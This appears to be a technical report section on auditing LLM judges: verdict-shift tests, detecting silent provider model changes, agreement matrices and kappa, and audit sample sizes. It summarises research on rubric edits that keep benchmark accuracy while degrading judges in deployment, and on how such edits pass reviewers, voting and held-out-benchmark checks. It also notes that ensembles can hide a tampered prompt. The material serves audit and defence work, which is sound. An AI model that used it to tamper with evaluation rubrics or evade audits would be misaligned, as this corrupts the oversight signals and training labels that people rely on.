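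An attribute of the responses can also define the direction of a shift, as length does in the router example. A program can measure the attribute without labels. Refusal is a natural choice for a safety judge. The auditor keeps the pairs in which exactly one response refuses and counts the verdicts that moved towards the refusal. A shift towards an attribute doesn't show whether the new verdicts are better or worse, and an auditor who checks only length will miss a rubric edit that makes the judge favor flattery.

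It therefore makes sense to test several attributes, chosen before anyone looks at the verdicts. Each attribute needs its own benign band, because harmless rewordings may shift the judge's preference for length a lot and its treatment of refusals hardly at all. With ten attributes, one is quite likely to fall slightly outside its band by chance, so if only one narrowly misses, it makes sense to repeat the test on new items before acting on the result.

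### A measured case of harmful edits

The results on tampered rubrics in the survey by Chen and colleagues come from *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, by Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026). They studied rubric edits that preserve a judge's accuracy on the benchmark used to check it but reduce its accuracy in the domain where it is used. They call this rubric-induced preference drift. It occurs when agreement with a trusted reference signal, such as human labels, falls by more than a chosen margin τ in the domain of use but by no more than a small tolerance ε on the benchmark. The definition does not depend on intent, so an honest revision can meet it.

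The table gives results for the judge Qwen3-14B on 1,000 test pairs from each domain. The last column comes from a comparison rubric that the researchers revised to do well on the benchmark, without trying to cause harm elsewhere.

| Benchmark → domain of use | Accuracy on the benchmark | Accuracy in the domain of use | Change in the domain of use | Same, for the benchmark-only revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
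| UltraFeedback → real-world questions from Chatbot Arena | 0.728 → 0.732 | 0.619 → 0.524 | −9.5 points | −1.5 points |
| UltraFeedback → creative writing from Chatbot Arena | 0.728 → 0.721 | 0.591 → 0.545 | −4.6 points | −0.9 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → RMB | 0.686 → 0.706 | 0.826 → 0.547 | −27.9 points | +2.4 points |
| Anthropic hh-rlhf → PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.674 → 0.691 | 0.698 → 0.627 | −7.1 points | −4.7 points |

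The first two rows concern helpfulness and the last two harmlessness. In the first row, the edit corrected a net four verdicts per 1,000 on the benchmark but made a net 95 per 1,000 wrong on the real-world questions. An owner who looked only at the benchmark would have seen a slight improvement and approved the edit. In the third row, the judge's accuracy fell from more than 80% of pairs to not much more than 50%.

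The edits also transferred to judges they had not been fitted to. With the rubric from the third row, accuracy on RMB fell from 0.822 to 0.605 for Gemma-3-27B and from 0.731 to 0.543 for DeepSeek-V3.

The last column of the table gives reason not to infer intent from the size of a shift. On the fourth pair of datasets, the benchmark-only revision lowered Qwen's accuracy by 4.7 points, against 7.1 for the harmful edit. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the drops were 3.8 and 3.9 points, too close to tell the two edits apart by their effect on accuracy. This is only one well-meant revision per setting, far too few to establish the range of shifts that benign revisions cause. The paper is also unclear on whether the final choice among candidate rubrics ignored the domain of use as completely as the revision did.

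#### Reviewers preferred the edited rubrics

Ding and colleagues also tested whether reviewers would have rejected these edits. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1-mini and human reviewers compared each edited rubric with the original without knowing which was which, with 30 comparisons per reviewer type in each setting. Both models consistently preferred the edited rubrics, and the human reviewers favored them too. DeepSeek-V3 had written the edits, so it may have favored its own writing, but that can't explain the preferences of GPT-4.1-mini and the human reviewers.

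Ding and colleagues conclude that poor rubric quality doesn't explain the drift. But the models had to say which rubric was better designed. An auditor also needs to know whether the two rubrics call for the same decisions, and a well-designed rubric can easily call for different ones. In the paper's helpfulness example, the original lists depth and level of detail among its criteria, while under the edited version the judge should favor direct answers and mark down extra context. Ding and colleagues describe their edits as preserving the criteria, but a reader comparing the two texts would probably have disagreed, and could have guessed that length was the attribute to test.

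The verdicts in the examples moved as one would expect from that text. On a technical question where the user wanted a short answer, the judge switched its preference from a fuller response to a minimal, less informative one. Under the edited harmlessness rubric, it leaned towards refusals and very short replies even when the question was harmless.

#### Models trained on the altered labels

To measure the effect on training, Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 response pairs per domain under the original rubric and again under the edited one. They trained copies of the same small models on each set of labels with direct preference optimization. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained models' answers to 1,000 new questions. The table shows how often the LLaMA-3-8B model trained on the edited rubric's labels beat the one trained on the original rubric's labels. 50% would mean no difference.

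| Training labels | Questions | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain of use only | Domain of use | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Benchmark only | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Both | Domain of use | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |

The second row is surprising because the judge's accuracy on benchmark pairs had not fallen, yet labels from those pairs alone produced worse models. The edited rubric must have changed the benchmark labels without changing the judge's accuracy, for example by correcting some verdicts and spoiling others, with every change favoring short answers. Ding and colleagues don't report flips or signed shifts on the benchmark. Comparing verdicts with those from the original rubric item by item, with pairs sorted by length or refusal, might have exposed the edit even on the benchmark.

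DeepSeek-V3 may favor longer answers, which would count against a model trained to be brief. But two separate reward models, which score responses numerically, gave similar results on the domain of use, with win rates of around 40%. Their scores were often no better for the models trained on the altered labels than for the models before training.

#### How three defences performed

Ding and colleagues tested three common safeguards. The first column of figures below repeats the loss in accuracy in the domain of use with no safeguard, and the other columns give the loss that remained with each one. All figures are in percentage points relative to Qwen3-14B with the original rubric.

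| Domain of use | No defence | Worked examples | Vote of three judges | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The worked examples were two or four pairs, shown to the judge with the verdicts that the original rubric called for. They barely helped, even though the table reports results for whichever number of examples worked better. This may be because none of them came from the domain of use.

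In the vote, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek all judged with the same edited rubric, and the majority decided. Because the edits transferred between judges, the three mostly made the same errors. The figures may understate the loss that remains after voting, because the baseline is Qwen alone with the original rubric, and all three judges voting with that rubric might have done better.

Requiring a rubric to hold its accuracy on a second benchmark as well helped on three of the four domains but did nothing on RMB. There, the rubric that caused the 27.9-point drop raised accuracy on the second benchmark from 0.869 to 0.892. Ding and colleagues applied this requirement to rubrics they already had, so an editor who knew about the second benchmark in advance could probably do more damage than the table shows.

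They did not test a comparison with a frozen reference on items from the domain of use. A rough calculation suggests that such a comparison would have detected most of these edits. A fall of 9.5 points on 1,000 items means that at least 95 verdicts changed. Even if 400 had changed in total, a split of about 248 in one direction and 153 in the other would be extremely unlikely by chance. The creative-writing edit, which moved a net 46 verdicts, would also have been distinguishable from noise. It is unknown whether it would have been distinguishable from harmless rewording, since nobody measured how much harmless rewording moves verdicts.

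### Taking items from the domain of use

Two of the three defences, the worked examples and the second benchmark, relied on material from outside the domain of use. The frozen-reference comparison has the same weakness if the auditor runs it on the wrong items. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* gives an example that involved no hostile editor. The task was to grade security reports on 12 synthetic cloud systems. One safeguard compared each revised checklist with the current one on labelled reports from four of the systems, and accepted the revision if the results were no worse. It accepted a revision that changed no verdicts on those four systems but reduced the share of correct reports that passed on the other eight from 95.8% to 70.8%.

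The best items for comparing the rubrics are a random sample of what the judge grades in practice, such as last month's support questions with the responses it compared. The attribute method needs no labels, so the sample can be large. People can label part of it to check accuracy.

The auditor should also compute the signed shift separately for each major type of item, because a rubric edit that biases verdicts only on billing questions could go unnoticed in an average over all support questions. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found a similar problem with monitoring a product's quality over time. When Li pooled all topics, a mild fall in quality confined to one topic went undetected at every sampling rate tested. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it on the same budget.

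### When the provider changes the model

A judge can change even when its prompt is frozen. A provider can fine-tune the model behind an interface, compress its weights or edit a hidden system prompt, all of which *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists among the changes a user may want to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) estimated how often such changes happen by sending hourly requests to 189 model endpoints at 10 providers for over four months and tracking the probabilities that the models gave to a single output token. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about one endpoint in seven. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers had no official record to check the changes against, and two of the providers they contacted said they could not share details.

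The auditor should never compare the suspect prompt's new verdicts with the reference's stored ones, since a difference could come from the edit or from a change in the model. Rerunning the reference on the current model separates the two causes.

| Comparison | What a difference beyond noise indicates |
|---|---|
| Reference stored earlier against reference rerun today | The model or its settings have changed |
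| Reference rerun today against suspect run today | The edit moves verdicts |

A small set of items is often enough for the first comparison. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, had every judge rescore the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start of data collection, at the change of day and at the end. It did this because some model names are aliases that a provider can point at a different model. Twelve essays would reveal a large change but could easily miss a slight one. Statistical detectors that examine generated text can be more sensitive, though *You've Changed* (2025) acknowledges that its own detector can flag a modified model without identifying why an application's behavior changed.

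Li's monitor handles judges that run continuously. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors. The anchor responses never change, so a decline in the product can't affect their scores. If those scores drift away from the human labels, the judge has changed. The monitor tests for drift towards both leniency and harshness. It attributed a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash to the judge in 60 of 60 runs. It did the same for a stricter scoring prompt in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset.

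A new model and a new prompt can both change the judge's verdicts on the anchors, so the auditor needs the prompt's hash to tell them apart. If the verdicts have changed but the hash has not, the auditor can look for a changed model, setting or parser.

Li also warns against repeating an ordinary significance test each time new data arrives, because every repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. In Li's simulations, a common version of this practice raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. An owner who reruns the reference comparison every week should use a test designed for repeated checks, as Li does, or set a much stricter threshold.

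#### What a new model version does to the reference

Owners also change models on purpose, when a provider releases a new version or retires the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave successive versions of several judges the same scoring prompt and the same machine-learning research proposals. Newer versions were not consistently stricter. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 test proposals, while Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones.

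The change from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 was the most serious. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific comment on each one, so anyone reading the comments would have thought the judge was working.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on items from the judge's own domain before the new version goes into use. Each kind of change needs a different response.

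| What changed | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell items apart | More than half of the scores take one value, or sound and flawed items score almost alike | Don't use the new judge |
| Order of the items | The two versions rank items less consistently than either version does when it repeats itself | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Overall level | Over 10% of items cross the pass mark, but the order holds | Adjust the scores with the test items |

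They set these thresholds after seeing part of their data, then applied them unchanged to the GPT pair and a DeepSeek pair. For the GPT pair, the audit correctly identified a change of level but underestimated its size. On the 48 test items, 12.5% of proposals crossed the pass mark, compared with 33% in the larger pool.

In one of their checks, a paraphrase of the scoring prompt partly corrected the narrow spread of Mistral Small 3.2's scores, widening it from 0.31 to 0.53, but left version 3.1 unchanged. The two versions therefore differed in their sensitivity to wording as well as in their scores. After any change of model, the auditor needs to run the harmless variants again, because the benign band measured on the old version may be far too narrow or too wide for the new one.

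### When the owner has good reason to revise the rubric

Rubrics need revising. For example, the owner of the router rubric may notice that it never asks for the warning about the Wi-Fi password, and add it. *PReMISE* (2026), a method from Amazon for building and auditing rubrics, treats a rubric as the specification of a measurement, so the same judge measures something different when the rubric is revised. A comparison with the old reference should then show a shift, and if it doesn't, the new rubric has failed.

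The size of the shift doesn't show whether a revision made the rubric better or worse. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* reports large shifts in both directions. A model-drafted checklist for the security reports passed only 5.6% of the correct ones, because it required repair advice that wasn't part of the task. After Claude Opus saw 36 reports with pass-or-fail labels and revised the checklist once, it passed more than 80% and still caught the flawed reports. Opus also reviewed a good hand-written checklist for gaps and ambiguity over four rounds, without labels, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one trial and to 11.1% in another. Both revisions were made in good faith and would have fallen far outside any benign band, so only the labels showed which one was the improvement.

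An owner can revise a rubric and still audit it by treating the revision as a directional test. Before running anything, the owner writes down what the revision should change and on which items. If the router rubric now requires the password warning, verdicts should move towards the response with the warning in pairs where only one response has it. On the remaining pairs, the signed shift on length, refusal and the other attributes should stay inside the benign band. A larger shift is an unintended side effect, which is worth finding whether the editor was careless or hostile.

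Checklists allow finer control because the owner can freeze individual checks and leave the rest open to revision. The best safeguard in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* prevented a model from deleting or rewriting checks that came from people or labelled data, and it rejected new checks that failed correct reports. With this safeguard, nine of ten chains of revisions stayed within five points of their starting quality on systems outside the calibration set. In the tenth, the software did not recognize a reworded check as an old one. Letting the model only delete or merge checks did no harm on the security reports but caused a drop of about eight points on a set of human-labelled summaries, where merging produced longer checks.

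Once the owner approves a revision, it becomes the new reference, with its own hash and a newly measured band. The old reference is still useful because small changes can add up. With a band that runs to +3.1, five successive edits that each move verdicts 2.5 points towards short responses would each pass against the previous version, but together they could raise the short response's win rate by 12.5 points. The auditor can catch this by testing each new version against both the latest reference and the oldest one whose criteria still apply.

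## Agreement across several judge prompts

Comparing a suspect rubric with a frozen reference requires a reference the owner trusts. If the original prompt is lost, or its wording may itself be unusual, the auditor can run several equivalent prompts on the same items and compare each prompt's verdicts with those of all the others.

### The agreement matrix

In this invented example, a judge chooses between a short and a long response to each of 200 support questions. Four prompts use the versions of the router rubric from the rephrasing table above, and the fifth adds the clause about getting straight to the fix. Each cell gives the share of questions on which two prompts produce the same verdict. The diagonal holds the repeat baseline.

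| | Original | Synonyms | Syntax | Role framing | Extra clause | Short response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 42% |
| **Synonyms** | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 43% |
| **Syntax** | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 40% |
| **Role framing** | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 43% |
| **Extra clause** | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 55% |

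The first four prompts agree with one another on 91% to 95% of items, but the fifth agrees with them on only 80% to 83%. Agreement rates don't show which way the verdicts differ, so the auditor also needs the last column, which shows that the fifth prompt favors short responses.

Next, the auditor lists the items on which the prompts split. Suppose that on 58 of the 200 items, exactly one prompt differs from the other four. The fifth prompt is the one that differs on 30 of them, and on 28 of those it picks the short response. When an item splits three to two, the two responses may be equally good, or the rubric may not cover the case, so a person should read it.

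A prompt whose verdicts differ from those of the other prompts may be sound, and may even be the best of the set. If the other four paraphrases had all dropped the same criterion, the prompt that kept it would be the outlier.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Two prompts can agree on most replies just because both pass nearly everything. Suppose each passes 95 of 100 replies, and they both pass 91 and both fail one. Their raw agreement is 92%. But if each prompt passed 95% of replies at random, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them.

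Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond that level. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below it. Here it is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.16. If each prompt had passed 50 replies and the two had still agreed on 92, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84. Anyone using the judge to find bad replies should worry about the 0.16, since only one of the nine replies that failed under at least one prompt failed under both.

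Kappa can also be very low when raters barely differ. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether 100 altered texts had changed in the intended way. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98, which gives 98% agreement and a kappa of zero. An auditor should report raw agreement and pass rates next to kappa.

The correction also helps with results from small samples. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) tried three phrasings of one judge instruction on 50 comparisons between two methods. The judge preferred one of the methods on 40%, 48% or 66% of items, depending on the phrasing, and pairs of phrasings agreed on 46% to 60% of items. Chance alone would produce 47% to 50% agreement if the judge always picked a side.

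With more than two prompts, Fleiss's kappa averages agreement over every pair and estimates chance agreement from the pooled verdicts. It treats all disagreements as equal, so on a ten-point scale a move from 7 to 8 counts the same as a move from 1 to 10.

### Five paraphrases on twelve datasets

Subasic and colleagues used 12 datasets and prompts from six judge families, or kinds of judging task, such as rating dialogue or checking an answer against its source. Not every family suits every dataset, which left 33 combinations of family and dataset. Five models judged each combination under the original prompt and four paraphrases, validated as described earlier, for a total of 825 conditions.

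The paper contains several kappas that are easy to confuse.

| Fleiss's kappa | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.89 | One model's agreement with itself over five runs of the same prompt, at a temperature close to zero |
| 0.39 | The same, at temperature 0.7 |
| 0.80 | Agreement between human annotators who graded under the paraphrased instructions |
| 0.40 | One model's agreement across the five prompts, averaged over eight judging tasks and five models |
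| 0.24 | Agreement across the five prompts as the paper's text quotes it, without a definition |

The main claim is a fall from 0.89 to 0.24. The text also gives 0.21 for yes-or-no tasks and 0.28 for ratings, so 0.24 may be an average over all 33 combinations, or it may pool different models' verdicts. The fall is large whether 0.89 is compared with 0.24 or with 0.40, but 0.40 is the better comparison because it also holds the model fixed, although it leaves out the summary ratings.

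Agreement varied widely between tasks. GPT-oss-120B scored 0.85 on answer correctness but 0.15 on whether a dialogue response is interesting. Tasks where the judge has something to check against averaged 0.47 (correctness) and 0.69 (faithfulness to a source), compared with 0.26 to 0.39 for more subjective tasks. Some of the disagreement may come from changes in meaning rather than wording, because the task of judging whether a response is "understandable", which averaged 0.31, used the loosely matched paraphrase discussed earlier.

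The human and judge figures are only roughly comparable. The human figures measure agreement between different people, while the judge's figure measures one model's agreement with itself, which ought to favor the model. But Subasic and colleagues normalized the human figures to a scale from 0 to 1. Kappa can be negative, and if they rescaled it by adding 1 and halving, 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60. Human agreement would still be higher than the judge's, but by a smaller margin.

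It is also unclear how well the result applies to newer judges. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 and concluded that the problem persists, but they measured agreement between the two models, which is only weak evidence of how rewording affects GPT-5.1's verdicts.

Some edits change far fewer verdicts. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations (92%) after a change to the judge's system prompt, and the changes in the other 24 had no dominant direction.

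### Rankings that reverse

Unstable verdicts matter most to a benchmark when they change which model wins. Subasic and colleagues used one judge model to rank four models under each of the five prompts, with 100 samples per task and results averaged over three folds. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, from 1 when they match to −1 when one reverses the other.

| Task | Rank positions that changed between prompts | Kendall's τ |
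|---|---|---|
| Correctness on SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 43.3% | 0.18 |
| Summary quality on SummEval | 40.0% | 0.64 |
| MT-Bench prompt on persona dialogues | 10.0% | 0.80 |
| Dialogue quality on Topical-Chat | 10.0% | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench prompt on DailyDialog | 0.0% | 1.00 |

On SQuAD v2, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to fourth, even though item-level agreement on correctness was higher than under the MT-Bench prompt (0.47 against 0.28). This is probably because the models' scores were close. If two models answer 88 and 90 of 100 questions correctly, a few changed verdicts can swap their ranks, whereas reversing a large gap takes many. The 43.3% therefore depends on how close these four models were as well as on the judge.

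The five wordings were about equally good on average. On the three datasets with human ratings, the best prompt's correlation with those ratings was at most 0.02 higher than the original prompt's.

### Combining the prompts

If no wording is clearly best, the owner can run several and combine the verdicts. Suppose five prompts give one response the ratings 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average is 3.2 and the most common rating is 2. No rating has the three votes needed for a strict majority, so a rule that requires one discards the item.

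The table gives each rule's correlation with human ratings. The first column comes from a separate analysis of the original prompt, so the comparison assumes that both analyses cover the same items.

| Dataset | Original prompt alone | Most common rating | Average | Strict majority, rest discarded | Strict majority, average for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
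| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues recommend the strict majority, which has the highest correlation on every dataset. But on tasks with more than two possible answers, only 58.73% of items reached a strict majority, and the rest, which are discarded, are probably the hardest. Dropping hard items raises the score even though no verdict changes. For example, a judge that is right on 90% of 60 easy items and 60% of 40 hard ones has an accuracy of 78%, which rises to 90% when the hard items are dropped.

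The last column includes the discarded items. With them included, plain averaging does better than the strict majority on Topical-Chat and LLM-Arena, while on Upheld the strict majority keeps most of its advantage. The original prompt's correlation on the retained items alone is missing. Someone who can send the discarded items to people may still want the strict majority, as long as they report how many items it drops.

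Averaging beats the single prompt on all three datasets, by 0.05 to 0.12, but it uses five calls instead of one. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they made no comparison at equal cost, so the gain may partly come from judging repeatedly. The obvious alternative is to repeat one prompt. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) requests eight completions of an unchanged prompt in a single call and averages the scores. Near temperature zero, a judge that gives 3 and 4 similar probabilities keeps producing the same score, whereas an average over runs at a higher temperature can fall in between. Five runs of one prompt at temperature 0.7 also vary about as much as five paraphrases near zero (0.39 against 0.40), so repetition produces enough variation for averaging to have an effect.

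A simple model, not taken from either paper, gives a reason to expect that averaging over paraphrases still works better than repeating one prompt. Suppose a rating is the sum of a fixed part, a wording effect with variance *W* and random noise with variance *E*. Averaging *k* runs of one prompt leaves a variance of *W* + *E*/*k*, while averaging one run of each of *k* prompts leaves (*W* + *E*)/*k*. With *W* = *E* = 1 and five calls, the variances are 1.2 and 0.4. The model assumes that all the wordings are equally valid.

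*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) offers some evidence that repeating a judgment doesn't remove the effect of prompt wording. Two judges each compared responses to ten questions, 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority verdict still differed between prompts in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. The sample is tiny (the exact 95% interval runs from 9% to 49%), and the second prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so wording alone may not explain the difference.

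#### Running the extra prompts only when needed

To reduce the number of judge calls, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to read an item with its rubric and predict whether the original prompt's verdict would match the strict majority of all five prompts. If it predicts a match, the judge runs only the original prompt. Otherwise the judge runs the other prompts too, stopping once three agree. They estimate that this takes an average of 1.99 calls instead of five and reproduces 86% of the decisions from the full set.

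The calculation is 0.6942 × 1 + 0.3058 × 4.247 = 1.99 calls per item, where 4.247 is the average with early stopping. It applies 69.42% to all items, but that is the share of *stable* items that the classifier recognizes. On the rating tasks, the original prompt matched a strict majority on only 44.0% of items. The classifier also mistakes 14.94% of the others for stable. The share of items that get one call is then 0.44 × 0.6942 + 0.56 × 0.1494, or about 39%, which raises the average to almost three calls.

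On yes-or-no tasks, the original prompt matched the majority 94.7% of the time, so the extra prompts add little there. The classifier's final training set had 369,625 samples, so this approach is practical only with a large volume of verdicts.

### Shared errors

Five prompts that agree may all be wrong, as with the length-measuring judge described earlier. Such shared errors are best documented in panels of different models, where one would expect errors to vary more than they do across prompts to a single model.

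Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority vote of 100 people. For each pair of judges, Kohli measured how strongly their errors coincided and averaged the correlations. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, the panel carries about as much information as

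*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.391, so *n* = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be defensible minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included items that divide people. On the items where at least 80% of people agreed, *n* was still only 2.67.

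Rewording the prompt for all nine judges left the figure at 2.17, and reversing the order of the answer options gave 2.15. The judges shared much the same errors whatever the wording.

Votes from a single model overlap even more. Yang and colleagues built juries by sampling one judge several times. On LLMBar, a benchmark with deliberately misleading responses, the error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Five such votes are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.4 independent ones by Kohli's formula, which Yang and colleagues don't use. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 0.463 with one vote to 0.482 with five, but this is weak evidence by itself because voting can't correct a judge that is usually wrong. The stronger evidence is that predictions assuming independent votes missed the juries' accuracy by a median of 7.8 points, and allowing for the correlation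 cut this to 0.8.

Those juries used a single prompt. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) also varied the prompt format in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Five small open-weight models each judged pairs of responses in two formats, choosing directly and rating both responses first. The ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Pairs of judges with the same format shared errors no more than pairs with different formats (a difference of 0.000, with an interval of ±0.014), so on this evidence, varying the format adds little independence.

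More accurate judges still make correlated errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the same benchmark's items, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Correlated votes also distort significance tests. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' resampled comparisons, one system was significantly better when every vote counted as a separate observation but not when each item counted once. An auditor who runs five prompts on 200 items therefore has 200 observations, not 1,000.

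The matrix can therefore measure only stability. To measure correctness, the auditor needs human labels on at least a sample. If a panel's verdicts are used directly in decisions, its owner can also check the risky ones against evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this for factual claims by sending a panel's "accept" verdicts to a source-based check when the judges are likely to have missed the same error.

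### An ensemble can hide a tampered prompt

Combining prompts may improve verdicts while making tampering harder to find. In the invented matrix, at most one prompt's verdict differs from the others on each item. A majority vote of the five prompts removes these differences, so the short response wins 42% of the time, as it does under the original prompt. Averaging the five win rates gives 44.6%, a shift of 2.6 points, which would fall inside a benign band like the one measured for the router rubric. An owner who sees only the combined verdicts would have no reason to look at the fifth prompt. If the owner later drops the other four to save money, the verdicts will show the fifth prompt's full bias.

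The ensemble gives no protection if the auditor writes the variants from the edited rubric, because they will all carry the extra clause and their verdicts will agree in favoring short responses. Voting across judge models recovered little accuracy for the same reason in tests by Ding and colleagues, where every judge used the altered rubric. The variants should come from text that the owner trusts. The owner should also store each prompt's verdicts separately and inspect the matrix before combining them. In the cheaper gated version, the original prompt alone decides many items, so its verdicts on those items need a separate check.

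### Judging the reliability of a single verdict

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) estimates, without human labels, how far to trust a panel's verdict on one item. Five judge models assessed every item in two benchmarks under six conditions, combining two response orders with three rubrics. The paper's risk score rises when the panel is undecided, when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' answers predict, and when changing the response order or rubric would be expected to change the verdict.

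The score ranked wrong verdicts as riskier than right ones more reliably than four simpler measures did. On Chatbot Arena, the panel was wrong on 34.3% of all test items but on only 19.5% of the half that the score rated least risky, against 22.2% for the best simpler measure. The score also did better on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. However, the Chatbot Arena test varied only the response order. On LLMBar, which was tested under all six conditions, the figures for the least risky half were 23.8% and 26.5%, a difference of about one item in about 40.

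The three rubrics don't all use the same criterion. The standard one instructs the judge to choose the better or correct option. The strict one adds that a response with "any material factual or instruction-following error should lose." Suppose one response solves the user's router problem but gets the model's release year wrong, and the other is accurate but useless. The first should win under the standard rubric, and the second under the strict one. If both contain a material error, the strict rubric doesn't determine which should win. On these items, the strict rubric therefore changes the meaning of the standard one. The third rubric, which instructs the judge to check facts and instructions before choosing, is closer to a paraphrase.

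This matters little for choosing which items a person should review, because a verdict that depends on how strict the rubric is may well deserve a second look. But an auditor who uses the sensitivity figure to measure wording effects should report the order swap, the strict rubric and the evidence-first rubric separately.

The sensitivity figure is also limited here because, in its statistical model, a changed condition shifts a given judge's log-odds by the same amount on every item. An item's score therefore depends on how close the panel is to a tie and which judges assessed the item, not on whether its own verdict flipped.

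## How many rewordings, items and repeats are needed

The examples so far used round numbers, with twelve harmless variants and 1,000 items for the comparison with a frozen reference, and five prompts and 200 items for the agreement matrix. The number of judge calls in an audit (the perturbation budget) is prompts times items times repeats. If the judge compares two responses, showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls.

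The number of rewordings limits how confidently an auditor can say that an edit's effect differs from that of a harmless edit. The number of items limits how small a shift the audit can detect, and repeats show how much of the movement in verdicts is noise. Adding more of one doesn't make up for having too few of another.

### Rewordings

In the router example, the suspect rubric moved verdicts 7.7 points towards short responses, while twelve harmless rewordings produced shifts between −1.9 and +3.1. Ignoring sign, the suspect's shift is the largest of the thirteen. If its edit were just another harmless rewording, each of the thirteen would be equally likely to rank first, so the suspect would do so by chance one time in 13, or about 8%. A test based on rank alone therefore can't reach significance at 5% with only twelve rewordings, however large the suspect's shift.

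If *b* of *K* harmless rewordings shift verdicts at least as much as the suspect does, the p-value is

p = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *K*)

*Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) derives this kind of formula for tests that compare an observed result with random reshufflings of the data. With *K* harmless rewordings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*K* + 1), so an auditor needs at least 19 rewordings to reach 5% and 99 to reach 1%.

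The rank ignores how far the suspect wording is ahead of the others. An auditor who assumes that harmless shifts follow a normal distribution could call 7.7 points extreme with only twelve variants, but can't check from a dozen values whether that assumption holds for rare, large shifts.

#### Matching the harmless edits to the suspect

The formula works if the shifts are exchangeable, meaning that when the edit being tested is harmless, every ordering of the *K* + 1 shifts is equally likely. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) proves the p-value valid under a condition of this kind. If the condition fails, the p-value can be badly wrong. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) constructs an example with no real effect where the p-value still takes its lowest possible value, 1/*n* for *n* observations, about 18% of the time. With 100 observations, a valid test would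 do so at most 1% of the time.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a permutation test as a test of exchangeability. In a rubric audit, a small p-value therefore shows that the suspect edit differs from the harmless ones in some way, but the difference may only be that it is longer. Suppose harmless synonym swaps produce shifts with a standard deviation of 1 point, and harmless added clauses produce shifts with a standard deviation of 2 because they change more of the text. A harmless added clause would then produce the largest shift when compared with 19 synonym swaps about 30% of the time instead of 5% (own arithmetic, assuming normal distributions centred on zero).

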